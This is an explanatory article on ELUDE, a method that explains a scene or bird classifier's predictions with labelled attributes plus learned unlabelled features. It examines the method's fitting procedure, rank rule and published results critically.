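# ELUDE: explaining an image classifier with labelled attributes and learned unlabelled features

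## What is ELUDE, and how does it split a classifier's predictions?

ELUDE (Explanation via Labelled and Unlabelled DEcomposition) is a method for explaining image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture one class from a fixed list, such as "bedroom" or "highway". Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *ELUDE*, a June 2022 paper from Princeton University. The method first reproduces as many of a classifier's predictions as it can from properties that people have labelled in images. It then learns a few unnamed features to account for much of the rest. Ramaswamy (2024) still listed the paper as a preprint in a December 2024 curriculum vitae, and Ramaswamy's publication page links to no code for it.

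The labelled properties are attributes (many papers call them concepts), such as "sky" or "bed", that people have marked as present or absent in each image. Explanations built from attributes alone existed before ELUDE. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives a typical one for a photo that a scene classifier put in the class "bedroom". A bed adds 4.2 to the score, sky adds 1.3, a coffee table subtracts 1.5, a sofa subtracts 1.3, and so on through 37 attributes. Such a list can only contain attributes that somebody labelled. If the classifier also responds to patterned wallpaper but nobody labelled wallpaper, the list will omit it, and a reader can't tell from the list that anything is missing. ELUDE keeps the list and adds a second part to cover what the labelled attributes don't explain.

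The networks that ELUDE explains turn an image x into a list of d numbers, the feature vector f(x), just before their last step. In ResNet18, the network that Ramaswamy and colleagues mostly explain, d is 512. The last step, the final linear layer, computes a score for each class by multiplying every number in f(x) by a weight and adding up the results. The network predicts the class with the highest score. Anything in the image that affects the prediction has to pass through f(x), so f(x) is the natural place for ELUDE to look for whatever the attributes miss.

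Fitting an explanation also requires images with attribute labels. A classifier's own training images rarely have them, so ELUDE uses a separate collection that does, called a probe dataset. To explain a classifier trained on the photo collection Places365, Ramaswamy and colleagues used about 20,000 images from another collection, ADE20k. In most of their scene experiments, the attributes were the 112 objects and object parts that occur in at least 150 of the images used for fitting.

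### Fitting the two parts

The procedure first runs the classifier on the N probe images and records the predicted class ŷ for each. These predictions are the target for the remaining steps, even when they are wrong, because an explanation of the classifier should reproduce its mistakes too.

Then comes the attribute part. Each image has a list A(x) of K zeros and ones, with a one for every attribute present. A matrix of weights W_A turns the list into one score per class, and the weights are the solution of

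$$\min_{W_A}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{CrossEntropy}\big(\hat y_i,\ W_A^{T}A(x_i)\big)+\lambda_1\lVert W_A\rVert_1$$

Cross-entropy measures how badly the scores match the classifier's choice, ŷ. The scores are converted into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, and the cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability given to ŷ. It is close to zero when ŷ gets nearly all the probability, and it grows without limit as that probability falls toward zero.

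The last term is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of all the weights times a constant λ₁. Moving any weight away from zero raises the penalty by λ₁ per unit, however small the weight. If an attribute improves the match by less than λ₁ per unit of weight, its best weight is exactly zero and it drops out of the explanation. A penalty on squared weights would leave weak attributes with tiny weights, because it rises ever more slowly as a weight gets closer to zero. The L1 penalty also keeps the remaining attributes' weights smaller than the values that would fit best, because each weight stops growing once a further increase would improve the match by less than λ₁ per unit.

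With W_A frozen, each probe image has fixed attribute scores, written sᵢ = W_AᵀA(xᵢ). ELUDE then fits the remainder, a second linear model that works on the feature vector:

$$\min_{U,V:\ \mathrm{rank}(U)=r}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{CrossEntropy}\big(\hat y_i,\ s_i+V^{T}U f(x_i)\big)$$

The attribute scores stay as they were, and the remainder adds a correction to each. Without a restriction the remainder would need a full grid of weights W_f, one for every feature and class, and would be as hard to read as the classifier's own final layer. ELUDE instead writes W_f as the product UᵀV, which turns the remainder's scores W_fᵀf(x) into VᵀUf(x). U condenses the feature vector into r numbers, the unlabelled features Uf(x), and V gives each of them a weight for each class. The number r is the rank. For M classes, leaving aside the constant entry that carries the intercept, the pieces have these sizes:

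| Piece | Content | Size | 16 scene categories, r = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A(x) | attribute labels of one image | K | 112 |
| W_A | weight of each attribute for each class | K × M | 112 × 16 |
| f(x) | feature vector of one image | d | 512 |
| U | recipe for the unlabelled features | r × d | 8 × 512 |
| Uf(x) | unlabelled features of one image | r | 8 |
| V | weight of each unlabelled feature for each class | r × M | 8 × 16 |

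The column of W_A for "bedroom" shows which attributes generally raise or lower the score for that class, which is a global explanation. For a single photo, the weights of the attributes present plus the contributions of the unlabelled features give a local explanation of that prediction. To interpret an unlabelled feature, one looks at the images on which it takes its highest and lowest values. One such set appeared to show castle-like buildings. One could then label castles throughout the probe dataset, add "castle" to the attributes and fit again.

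The data determine the unlabelled features only as a group, because the formula uses just the product of the two matrices. Replacing the r features with r different mixtures of themselves and adjusting V to compensate leaves every score the same. "Feature 1" from one run could therefore be a blend of features 1 and 3 from another, which complicates looking at the features one at a time.

The ELUDE code also departs a little from the first formula. It fits W_A with the Python library scikit-learn and its liblinear solver. According to the manual page for *sklearn.linear_model.LogisticRegression*, liblinear cannot minimise cross-entropy over many classes jointly. With 16 categories, it fits 16 separate yes-or-no models, each for one category against the rest. Nothing puts the 16 sets of scores on a common scale before they enter the second formula, so part of what the remainder does may be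 to rescale them.

### Why the attributes come first

ELUDE fits W_A before W_f because fitting both at once allows a solution that ignores the attributes. The classifier's final layer is itself a linear model on f(x), so setting W_f equal to that layer and every weight in W_A to zero reproduces every prediction. (Multiplying the layer's weights by a large constant even pushes the cross-entropy towards zero.) Information about beds is in both A(x) and f(x), and a joint fit does not favour attributing it to the label, whereas fitting W_A first does.

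Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) had used the same order a month earlier in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, but to build a readable classifier that would replace the original. They fitted a sparse linear model on concepts, held it fixed, and then fitted a linear residual on the feature vector, with the true classes as the target and no limit on the rank.

Because ELUDE fits the attributes first, it tends to overstate how much the classifier relies on them. The attribute part counts every prediction that the labels can reproduce, whatever the network computes internally. For example, if the classifier actually responds to a bright upper half of the picture, the label "sky" will predict that quite well and receive a large weight.

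### Binary labels and predicted classes

The attribute part uses human labels, not the network's own estimate of whether, say, a bed is present. In *UFO*, a follow-up from the same group, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) argue that people reason more easily with "a bed is present" than with "the probability of a bed is 0.74". They also mention that continuous values can carry information about other things, which seems a more serious problem. If the network's "bed" estimate tends to be 0.9 in homes and 0.7 in hotels, a linear model can exploit the difference, and the explanation will attribute it to "bed". A label of zero or one can't carry this extra information. However, a human label stays at one even when the network missed the bed entirely.

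ELUDE also fits only the predicted class, not the scores behind it, again to keep the explanation understandable. It treats an image that the classifier called a bedroom by 51% to 49% the same as one at 99%. Someone debugging a classifier would probably want the scores. The *UFO* paper grades explanations on two three-level scales, one for understandability and one for faithfulness, which is how much of the model's output the explanation has to match. On these scales, ELUDE is at the most understandable and least faithful levels.

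### Choosing the rank

A higher rank lets the explanation match more predictions but leaves more unlabelled features to interpret. A rank that is too low matches fewer, and it may also force several unrelated things into one feature. Ramaswamy and colleagues propose a rule for the middle ground. First drop the attributes altogether and find the smallest rank, r_all, at which unlabelled features alone can mimic the classifier. Then count the attributes that have non-zero weights in W_A, and call the count r_A. The rank for the remainder is roughly

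$$r \approx r_{all}-r_A$$

and in practice a power of two close to it. The idea is that the classifier depends on about r_all separate pieces of information, and each attribute in use supplies one. If 20 features suffice on their own and the attribute part uses 12 attributes, about 8 pieces should be missing.

The subtraction rule only works if the attributes do not duplicate each other, and ELUDE relies on the L1 penalty to limit duplication. When two labels carry much the same information, such as "bed" and "pillow", the penalty favours keeping one and dropping the other. But the rule also needs every attribute to account for one full direction of the feature space, which the penalty does not guarantee. For the classifier with 16 scene categories, the rule gave 3, but the paper used 8.

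### Indoors or outdoors

For the smallest model in the paper, Ramaswamy and colleagues grouped the Places365 scenes into indoor and outdoor, and fitted the attribute part to the classifier's choice between the two. With two classes, a single score is enough, where positive means outdoor and negative means indoor. Six of the 112 attributes kept a non-zero weight. Using only these six, the explanation reached an agreement of 95.7%, meaning it picked the classifier's class on that share of test images. The ceiling was 97.7%, the agreement of a linear model fitted on the whole feature vector with the same probe images.

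One photo shows a street with sky, a tree and a building. Another shows a room with a floor, a wall and a window, through which sky and a tree are visible.

| | Weight | Street | Room with window |
|---|---|---|---|
| sky | +2.14 | +2.14 | +2.14 |
| floor | −1.59 | | −1.59 |
| tree | +1.44 | +1.44 | +1.44 |
| wall | −1.32 | | −1.32 |
| building | +0.87 | +0.87 | |
| ceiling | −0.61 | | |
| **Attribute score** | | **+4.45** | **+0.67** |
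| Remainder (invented) | | +0.20 | −1.50 |
| **Total** | | **+4.65** | **−0.83** |

The street is classified as outdoor with a score of 4.45, which corresponds to a probability of about 99%. The room is also classified as outdoor, at about 66%, because the label "sky" has the same value for a strip of sky behind glass as for an open horizon. A visible ceiling would lower the room's score to +0.06, which is still on the outdoor side.

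The remainder could correct this. The paper reports no remainder for the two-class model, so the values in the table are made up for illustration. An unlabelled feature might respond to window frames, or to the even light of interiors, and contribute −1.50 to the room's score. The total would then be −0.83, which means indoor. A reader would learn that the six attributes do not account for this prediction, and could inspect the unlabelled feature.

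The paper doesn't report an intercept, the constant that a linear model normally adds to every score. Any intercept below −0.67 would classify the room as indoor without a remainder. The intercept may well be zero, because liblinear penalizes it like any other weight, according to the scikit-learn manual.

The weight of "ceiling" is less than half that of "wall", which is odd because a ceiling in the picture is close to proof that the photo was taken indoors. Most images with a ceiling probably also have a wall and a floor, so the label adds little once those are included, and the penalty shrinks its weight further.

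### Can the remainder contain labelled attributes?

The small ceiling weight matters for Ramaswamy and colleagues' claim that the remainder's subspace contributes to the prediction "while not being correlated with any of the attributes". Neither formula enforces this. The second rewards a better match with ŷ and limits the rank, but has no term comparing Uf(x) with A(x).

The L1 penalty in the first formula guarantees that some attribute information is left over. Without the penalty, the errors of the attribute part would cancel out across the images that contain any given attribute. With it, the errors for each attribute with a non-zero weight add up to exactly λ₁, in the direction of a weight that is too small. For the 16-category classifier, the paper sets scikit-learn's inverse penalty to 0.01, which makes the penalty a hundred times stricter than the library's default and λ₁ equal to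 100. If the weight of "bed" for the category "home/hotel" is positive, as one would expect, then the attribute part's probabilities for "home/hotel", summed over the images with a bed used in the fit, come to 100 less than the number of those images the classifier put in that category.

The remainder can make up for that shortfall. The authors assume that the network encodes the attributes linearly in f(x). If so, some combination of features approximates "bed", and the second formula puts no penalty on using it. The same is true of the attributes that the penalty removed, which are 106 of the 112 in the indoor/outdoor model. An unlabelled feature could therefore be a ceiling detector that compensates for the weak ceiling weight, while a reader takes it for something that nobody labelled. The remainder has only r features, so whether this happens depends on how much they could improve the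 fit by capturing something else.

The shrinkage problem also occurs in linear regression, where the L1-penalised method is called the lasso. *Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings* (2025) notes that with a strong signal the penalty can weaken large coefficients too much. Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017), in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, describe a standard remedy, the relaxed lasso, which refits the selected variables without the penalty and blends the two sets of weights. It performed best overall in their simulations. ELUDE could do the same refit before freezing W_A, and the errors for the surviving attributes would then cancel. The removed attributes would still be available to the remainder.

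A stronger fix is to penalise the overlap itself. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, studied networks that predict labelled concepts first and then the class, with a side channel for information the concepts miss. One of their remedies adds the squared covariances between the concepts and the side channel to the training loss. Another minimises their mutual information, which also covers non-linear dependence. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Concept-Residual Models*, found on five datasets that the standard version of these networks had significant overlap, and that minimising mutual information reduced it without hurting predictions.

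Those networks learn their side channel during training, whereas ELUDE learns its remainder after the attributes have explained as much as they can, so the overlap in ELUDE may well be smaller. Evidence from the most closely related method is mixed. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that their residual intervened only where the concept part was wrong, but they warn that it may dominate when the concepts are insufficient. On CIFAR100, a set of small images in 100 classes, accuracy rose from 52% with concepts alone to 68% with the residual.

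Zero correlation between the learned features and the labelled attributes may be the wrong goal. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) argues for a residual that adds missing information but still depends partly on the concepts, so that it adjusts when a person corrects one. ELUDE has no such corrections, but a feature for castles is useful even though it will correlate with the label "building" however it is fitted. The concern is a feature that merely duplicates a label. One could check for this by trying to predict each attribute from Uf(x), or by using a test from Zabounidis and colleagues that gives each image the attribute labels of another, randomly chosen image and measures how many predictions stay the same. The closest check in the ELUDE paper is a comparison of heatmaps, which show where in an image the remainder responds but not what it responds to.

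## How much of a scene classifier did ELUDE explain?

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ELUDE on a ResNet18 trained on Places365, at three levels of detail: indoor versus outdoor, 16 broad categories such as "home/hotel" and "workplace", and all 365 scenes. They split the ADE20k images into 11,839 for fitting the explanation, 3,947 for choosing settings such as the penalty and the rank, and 3,947 for measuring agreement. In *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2016) report that they took the images from three older collections, including Places, the source of the classifier's training data, and that a single expert outlined and named the objects.

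| Task | Attributes available | Ceiling | Attributes alone | With the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor/outdoor | 112 | 97.7% | 95.7% (6 in use) | none reported |
| 16 categories | 112 | 78.0% | 46.2% (29 in use) | over 70% at rank 4, over 75% at rank 8 |
| 365 scenes | 660 | 75.7% (from a later paper) | plotted, not stated | over 65% at rank 32, over 70% at rank 64 |

Six labelled attributes explain nearly all of the indoor/outdoor classifier's predictions, leaving little for the unlabelled features to explain. Predictions based on those attributes differ from the classifier's on about 170 of the 3,947 test images, compared with about 90 for the ceiling model. When there are 16 scene categories, labelled attributes explain less than half of the predictions.

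### What the ceiling measures

Some linear copies of the classifier do better than the ceiling, which the ELUDE paper calls an upper bound. The 365-way classifier's own final layer is one, and it agrees with the classifier 100% of the time. The same is true of the two smaller classifiers' final layers if Ramaswamy and colleagues replaced and retrained the final layer for each task. They describe doing so in *UFO*, which uses the same three tasks, but the ELUDE paper only mentions grouping the scenes.

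The ceiling therefore measures how much of the final layer one can recover from the probe images and the classifier's predictions for them, not the limit of linear explanations. For 365 scenes, that layer has 365 × 512 = 186,880 weights, and there are 11,839 images to fit them on. The classifier predicts only 121 of the scenes more than 25 times on ADE20k, which leaves at most 25 images of each of the others to learn from.

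The 75.7% in the table comes from *Overlooked Factors*, in which Ramaswamy and colleagues reset the final layer of the 365-way classifier and retrained it to copy its earlier predictions, using ADE20k as the probe dataset. With Pascal, another collection of photos with object labels, it reached only 63.7%. They attribute the shortfall to differences between the probe and training images, and conclude that ADE20k resembles Places365 somewhat more than Pascal does. The number of images could also explain part of the difference. Pascal has 10,103 images, so the 60% they used for fitting is about 6,060, roughly half as many as for ADE20k.

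The ceiling for 16 categories is barely higher than the one for 365 scenes, which is odd. A copy that picks the right scene also picks the right category, and many of its mistakes, such as calling a hotel room a bedroom, should still give the right category. The 16-category ceiling should therefore be well above 78.0%. But the two numbers come from different papers, and a retrained 16-way layer need not match the grouped scenes, so the small gap is only weak evidence that the ceiling model could have been better.

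Ramaswamy and colleagues defend the 78.0% agreement by pointing out that two earlier methods, Network Dissection and Interpretable Basis Decomposition, explain only 52.9% and 65.9% of a network's neurons. The comparison isn't very informative, because those two figures are percentages of neurons, while agreement is a percentage of images.

### How uneven the 46.2% is

The paper also gives a true positive rate for each of the 16 categories. This is the share of the test images assigned to a category by the classifier that the attribute part also assigned to it.

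| Category | True positive rate |
|---|---|
| Home/hotel | 99.0% |
| Commercial buildings and towns | 93.5% |
| Water, ice and snow | 60.6% |
| Forest, field and jungle | 40.2% |
| Workplace | 14.2% |
| Shopping and dining | 12.4% |
| Cultural and historical buildings | 6.5% |
| Cabins, gardens and farms | 4.7% |
| Outdoor transport | 3.2% |
| Each of the other seven | 0.0% |

The unweighted average of the 16 rates is 20.9%. Always answering with the same category would average 6.25%, so the attributes do carry information, but most of it concerns two categories. The 99.0% for "home/hotel" is less impressive than it looks, because the true positive rate ignores photos that the explanation wrongly puts in that category. The attribute part recognises few or none of the images in the other indoor categories, and it probably labels them "home/hotel" instead.

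ADE20k has many pictures of homes. Treder, Mayor-Torres and Teufel (2020), in *Deriving Visual Semantics from Spatial Context*, report that the dataset has 22,210 images with 872 scene labels, and that the most common label is "street", with 2,241 images. Kulkarni, Gokhale and colleagues (2020), in *Halluci-Net*, a paper on image synthesis, counted 1,528 bedrooms. That is about 7% of the dataset, before counting kitchens, bathrooms and living rooms.

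The ELUDE paper doesn't report a majority-class baseline, which is how often an explanation that ignored the image and always answered "home/hotel" would agree with the classifier. This equals the share of images the classifier labels "home/hotel". The share can't be above 46.7%, because the attributes explain 99.0% of those images, and that 99.0% is part of the 46.2% they explain overall. The published numbers don't narrow the share any further, so we can't tell how much of the 46.2% is due to the attributes.

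In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2025) proposed a test that would supply roughly the missing number. They studied methods that discover concepts without labels, not ELUDE, and argued that a sound measure should give a worse score to an explanation made of random concepts. The measures used in earlier papers failed this check. For ELUDE, one could shuffle the attribute labels among the images and refit W_A. The attribute part could then learn little more than how common each category is. Kumar and Ahuja also want a measure to count errors on the scores of all classes, which agreement does not do.

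### The penalty and the rare categories

Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the rates are low because ADE20k is unbalanced and lacks relevant attributes for some categories. The L1 penalty is probably another reason. In the 16-category fit, if an attribute has a positive weight for a category, the penalty makes the category's predicted probabilities, summed over the images with that attribute, 100 lower than the number of those images the classifier put in the category. The sum can't be negative, so that number must be above 100. For example, "shelf" can count in favour of "shopping and dining" only if the classifier put more than 100 of the images used in the fit that have a shelf in that category.

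This condition is hard to meet. Each of the 112 attributes had to fit at least 150 images. An attribute that fits only 150 can get a positive weight only if more than two thirds of them, or over 100, belong to a single category. A rare category may not have 100 images that share anything except walls and floors.

Negative weights are easier to get, because a common attribute such as "sky" appears in enough images to overcome the penalty. For example, the category for indoor sports and leisure has only one non-zero weight, a negative one for "sky". A bowling alley, a gym and a bedroom therefore all get the same score if no sky is visible, so the category's true positive rate of zero is unsurprising.

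ELUDE set the penalty where agreement levelled off as more weights became non-zero, so a looser penalty might not have raised the 46.2% by much. It could still have helped the rare categories, which hardly affect the total. A rate of 0.0% for a category therefore doesn't show that the labels are useless for it, or that the classifier ignores the labelled objects there.

The attribute lists for rare categories also depend on the fitting method. In *UFO*, Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a similar explanation with eight attributes per category, using a penalty on groups of weights. Its lists overlapped more with ELUDE's for categories that are common in ADE20k than for rare ones.

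With 365 scenes, the pattern is much the same, although the penalty is ten times weaker and there are 660 attributes. Of the 121 scenes that the classifier predicts more than 25 times, the attribute part never predicts 46, including arcades and hotel exteriors. It gets more than 80% right on eight scenes. Five are rooms in a home, such as kitchens and bathrooms, and the other three are streets, highways and skyscrapers.

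### Testing the rank rule

With 16 scene categories, the labelled attributes alone fall 31.8 percentage points short of the ceiling. Adding four unlabelled features closes about three quarters of that gap, and adding eight closes about nine tenths.

The rule for choosing the rank would have given 3, the difference between r_all = 32 and r_A = 29. Ramaswamy and colleagues used 8 because the true positive rates of individual categories began to stabilise there. Their explanation is that the 29 attributes don't capture all 16 categories and that the missing categories need more information.

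However, 32 can't be the true minimum for unlabelled features alone. The paper doesn't mention this, but it follows from the sizes of the matrices. The remainder's weights UᵀV form a grid with 512 rows and 16 columns, one column per category, and the rank of a matrix is never larger than its number of columns:

$$\mathrm{rank}(U^{T}V)\le\min(r,16)$$

Sixteen unlabelled features can produce any scores that 32 can. Fifteen are enough to give the same predicted category and cross-entropy, because neither changes when the same number is added to all 16 scores of an image. One can therefore subtract one category's score from all 16, which sets that category to zero and leaves only 15 scores to produce.

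The figure of 32 must therefore come from the fitting procedure. Perhaps the optimiser progresses faster with spare features, and the fits at lower ranks had not converged. If so, the figures for ranks 4 and 8 may also be too low.

With r_all at 15 or less, the rule gives at most 15 − 29 = −14. Taken literally, this means no remainder is needed, even though the attribute part disagrees with the classifier on more than half of the images. The rule fails because it subtracts the number of attributes from r_all, which is a different kind of count. The number of classes limits r_all but not the number of attributes with non-zero weights. The 29 attributes can change the 16 scores in at most 15 independent ways that matter, and they evidently don't cover all of those ways well.

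The cap also makes rank 8 less impressive. A linear explanation of 16 categories never needs more than 15 features, even without any attributes, so using 8 saves about half. Ramaswamy and colleagues present rank 8 as a large reduction of the feature space, which it is when compared with 512 features.

The paper doesn't report agreement for eight unlabelled features on their own, so it is unclear how much of that saving is due to the attributes. If those features alone already reach 70%, for example, the labels add very little once the remainder is in place. Fitting the remainder on top of the same shuffled labels would help by showing how far agreement drops from 75%.

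The result for 365 scenes is stronger in this respect. The cap there is 364, so a remainder of rank 64 is less than a fifth of what a linear model could use, and it comes within about six points of the 75.7% ceiling. But 64 unlabelled features are a lot to look through.

### What the unlabelled features looked like

With one or two features for the 16 categories, Ramaswamy and colleagues saw no clear themes in the images with the highest and lowest values on each feature. With four, castle-like buildings appeared at one end of one feature and people eating at one end of another. With eight, shop windows and golf courses appeared. For the 365-scene classifier at rank 4, one end of a feature showed collections of objects, but several features still mixed different things.

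These are the researchers' own impressions of a few extreme images per feature. They report no test of whether other people would name the features the same way. They also did not try adding "castle" to the attributes, which would have shown whether it accounts for part of the remainder.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also looked for the images that the whole remainder scores highest for each category. For shopping and dining, these showed shop windows, a plausible missing attribute. For the indoor cultural category, they showed what look like galleries, which the researchers acknowledge are just a subclass of the category. Knowing that the classifier puts galleries in this category doesn't explain how it recognises them. One would expect this result from a remainder that has to make up for the seven categories the attribute part never predicts. Seven unlabelled features would be enough to give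 each of these a separate score, so much of the rank-8 remainder could be category detectors.

The paper's only numerical check of the remainder's content uses Grad-CAM, which makes a heatmap of the image regions that raise a score. Ramaswamy and colleagues made one heatmap for the classifier and one for the remainder, kept the area of each above its 75th percentile, and compared that area with the outlines of the labelled objects. They measured overlap as intersection over union, the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. If the remainder contains what the attributes miss, its heatmaps should overlap less with labelled objects than the classifier's do.

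The remainder's heatmaps overlapped the objects by 6.5% on average, slightly less than the classifier's 8.8%, and their overlap was lower for 21 of 29 objects. Both averages are close to what chance could produce. If an object covers 10% of the picture and the hottest quarter of the heatmap is placed at random, the two can be expected to share 2.5% of the picture and together cover 32.5%, which is an overlap of 7.7%. The paper gives no chance level based on the real sizes of the objects, so it's hard to tell whether even the classifier's heatmaps overlap the objects more than chance would.

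The exceptions, where the remainder's heatmaps overlapped an object more than the classifier's did, were mostly background (wall, sky, floor and ceiling). All of these have labels, and the attribute part relies heavily on several of them. The remainder may be making up for weights that the penalty shrank, or it may simply respond to the edges of the picture, where Ramaswamy and colleagues often saw its hot areas. Zhou and colleagues found that the most frequent label at each position in an ADE20k image is sky, wall, building or floor, so a heatmap focused away from the central objects will tend to cover background.

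### Do the features carry over to other classifiers?

If U captures what the attributes miss in the feature space, the same unlabelled features should help explain other classifiers built on that space. Ramaswamy and colleagues have in mind transfer learning, where people take a trained network and fit a new final layer for their own task. They simulated this by cutting the 365-way classifier into 16 smaller ones, or heads, each choosing only among the scenes of one category. They dropped two heads that each predicted a single scene for nearly every ADE20k image, leaving 14.

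Each head got its own attribute weights and its own V, while U came from one of four sources: a separate fit for that head, a joint fit on all 14, the earlier fit on the 16 categories, or a random projection of the 512 features. The U from the 16 categories did worse than one fitted to the fine-grained heads but much better than the random projection. That advantage over the random projection was not guaranteed, since features that distinguish a home from a forest need not help distinguish a kitchen from a bathroom.

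ELUDE also fitted U on some of the heads and measured agreement on the rest. A U of rank 64 learned from three heads explained the others about as well as a U of rank 16 learned from all 14. Explaining heads that weren't used to fit U therefore took four times as many features, an eighth of the feature space.

A random projection is also a weak baseline, because it keeps directions in which the images barely differ as readily as directions in which they differ a lot. The first r principal components of f(x), the directions with the most variation, would be a stronger baseline, and they require neither attributes nor predictions. If they did as well, the transfer would reflect the general shape of the feature space rather than anything specific to ELUDE.

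All 14 heads are also parts of one final layer, which was trained together with the features on the same photos. A new layer for a different task, such as judging whether a room is tidy, could depend on directions that none of the scene heads use, but Ramaswamy and colleagues did not test one.

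## What did ELUDE find in a model designed to be interpretable?

Ramaswamy and colleagues also applied ELUDE to a concept bottleneck model, a network that predicts labelled attributes and then uses those predictions to choose a class. Its choices should be easy to explain. For example, it might choose "crow" because it gave high scores to black wings and a black bill. Yet ELUDE could reproduce only 29.4% of the model's predictions from labelled attributes, and the researchers conclude that such models are "still far from being fully interpretable". Whether that conclusion follows depends on which attribute labels ELUDE used, which they don't specify.

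### How a concept bottleneck model works

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) turned ordinary networks into bottleneck models by resizing one layer to have one unit per attribute and training each unit to match its attribute's label. The later layers receive only these units' scores, so a person can correct a wrong score and see how the prediction changes.

In the joint version, which ELUDE examined, the whole network learns both tasks at once:

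$$\min\ \sum_{i}\Big[L_{class}\big(h(f(x_i)),\,y_i\big)+\lambda\sum_{j}L_{attr}\big(f_j(x_i),\,c_{ij}\big)\Big]$$

Here f(x) is the list of attribute scores, h is the final layer, y is the true class and c is the attribute label. The constant λ sets how much the attributes matter compared with the class. In the sequential version, the attribute layer learns only from the attribute labels, and the final layer is fitted afterwards.

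The final layer receives the attribute scores as continuous numbers. These scores can carry information beyond whether an attribute is present, like a "bed" estimate that runs higher in homes than in hotels. Joint training rewards this if the extra information helps to tell two species apart. Researchers call the effect leakage, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form, task leakage, as a predicted attribute carrying more information about the class than the true attribute does.

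Joint training made Koh and colleagues' model more accurate than sequential training did. On bird photos, the joint model named the wrong species 19.9% of the time, compared with 24.3% for the sequential model and 17.5% for a standard network trained without attributes.

### The bird test

Those photos come from CUB, a dataset of 11,788 pictures of 200 bird species. For each photo, one crowdworker marked which of 312 attributes the bird had, such as wing colours and beak shapes. Because these marks are noisy, Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crow photos had the label "black wings", they gave that label to every crow photo. They then kept the 112 attributes that at least 10 species had after the vote.

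ELUDE used a joint model released by Koh and colleagues, with λ = 1. Koh and colleagues reported their CUB results for λ = 0.01, so the model that ELUDE explained put far more emphasis on the attributes and should, if anything, leak less. Ramaswamy and colleagues split the 5,794 CUB test images 60/20/20, which left about 3,476 images for fitting, or about 17 per species, and about 1,159 for measuring agreement. They did the same for a standard ResNet18 trained on CUB.

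| | Concept bottleneck model | Standard ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the feature vector | 112 | 512 |
| Agreement, attributes alone | 29.4% | 26.6% |
| Rank needed for over 80% | 8 | 32 |
| Ceiling | 89.3% (from a later paper) | not stated |

The introduction to the ELUDE paper gives the bottleneck model's rank as 16, but the results section and the appendix give 8. The ceiling, like the one for 365 scenes, comes from *Overlooked Factors*. Ramaswamy and colleagues expected a high figure because the CUB test photos resemble the training photos. The layer they refitted also has only 22,400 weights, about an eighth as many as the layer for 365 scenes.

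At rank 4, some of the unlabelled features picked out single kinds of bird. One end of one feature showed roadrunners, and others showed scissor-tailed flycatchers and rock wrens. The attribute part never recognised any of these three, so the few unlabelled features seem to cover classes that the labels missed.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also compared the attribute part's weights with those in the bottleneck model's own final layer. For each species, they listed the ten most important attributes under each set of weights. The two lists shared only 2 attributes on average, while two random lists of 10 out of 112 would share 0.9. Quite different weights can produce the same predictions, though, because many bird attributes go together (a bird with a black back often has black wings). The comparison also doesn't account for the possibility that the model's scores vary more for some attributes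 than for others, which would change how much a given weight matters.

Some of the attribute names look wrong, too. A spatulate (spoon-shaped) bill is among the ten most important attributes for 45 of the 200 species. Few birds have one, and it's hard to see how it could have passed a filter that keeps only attributes present in most photos of at least ten species. The names may be matched to the wrong labels. If the labels themselves are matched to the wrong units in the model, that alone would make the overlap too low.

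### Which labels did ELUDE use?

CUB has two sets of attribute labels: the crowdworkers' original labels for each photo, and the uniform labels that Koh and colleagues made for each species and used to train their bottleneck model. The ELUDE paper mentions only that it removed attributes found in fewer than 10 "images", which left 112, the same number Koh and colleagues got by counting species.

The uniform labels almost determine the species. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) replaced all of a bottleneck model's predicted attributes with the uniform labels, and the model's error on CUB fell to 0%. An attribute part fitted on such labels could therefore have learned to predict the true species almost every time. It would then have agreed with the bottleneck model whenever the model was right, which, judging by the error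 rates above, is probably on at least three quarters of the photos. The L1 penalty is unlikely to have prevented this, because with the setting ELUDE used on CUB, an attribute can get a positive weight for a species once the model has assigned three photos with that attribute to that species.

An agreement of 29.4% is far below that, so ELUDE probably used the labels for individual photos. Results from Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, strongly support this inference. They trained classifiers to name the species from the true per-photo labels of the same 112 attributes, without seeing the images. The best, a small neural network, was right on 37.5% of the test photos, and a linear model did slightly worse. They left out the uniform labels because a classifier could use them to look up the species. ELUDE's attribute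 part is linear, has a penalty and learned from fewer photos, so 29.4% is about what one would expect.

If this is right, the labels may explain under 30% of the predictions mainly because the labels are poor. Saralajew and colleagues found that the two sets of labels agree on only about 82% of image–attribute pairs, so about 20 of the 112 labels differ for a typical photo. Labels can differ because the bird's legs are hidden, because the crowdworker made a mistake, or because the bird is unusual for its species. For example, most black terns in CUB have black underparts, but a few have white ones. Shin and colleagues found that models trained on the uniform labels tended to predict black underparts even for the terns with white underparts, and needed to do so to name the species correctly. ELUDE would count this as a failure of the labels to explain the model, even though the model is using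 "black underparts" as it was trained to.

For the bottleneck model, ELUDE took the attribute layer as the feature vector, so each "unlabelled" feature in the remainder is a mixture of the model's own 112 attribute scores. Part of what these features add may be information the model gained by recognising attributes better than the crowdworkers did. Separating this from leakage would take a further test, such as refitting the attribute part with the uniform labels, or with the model's own scores rounded to zero or one.

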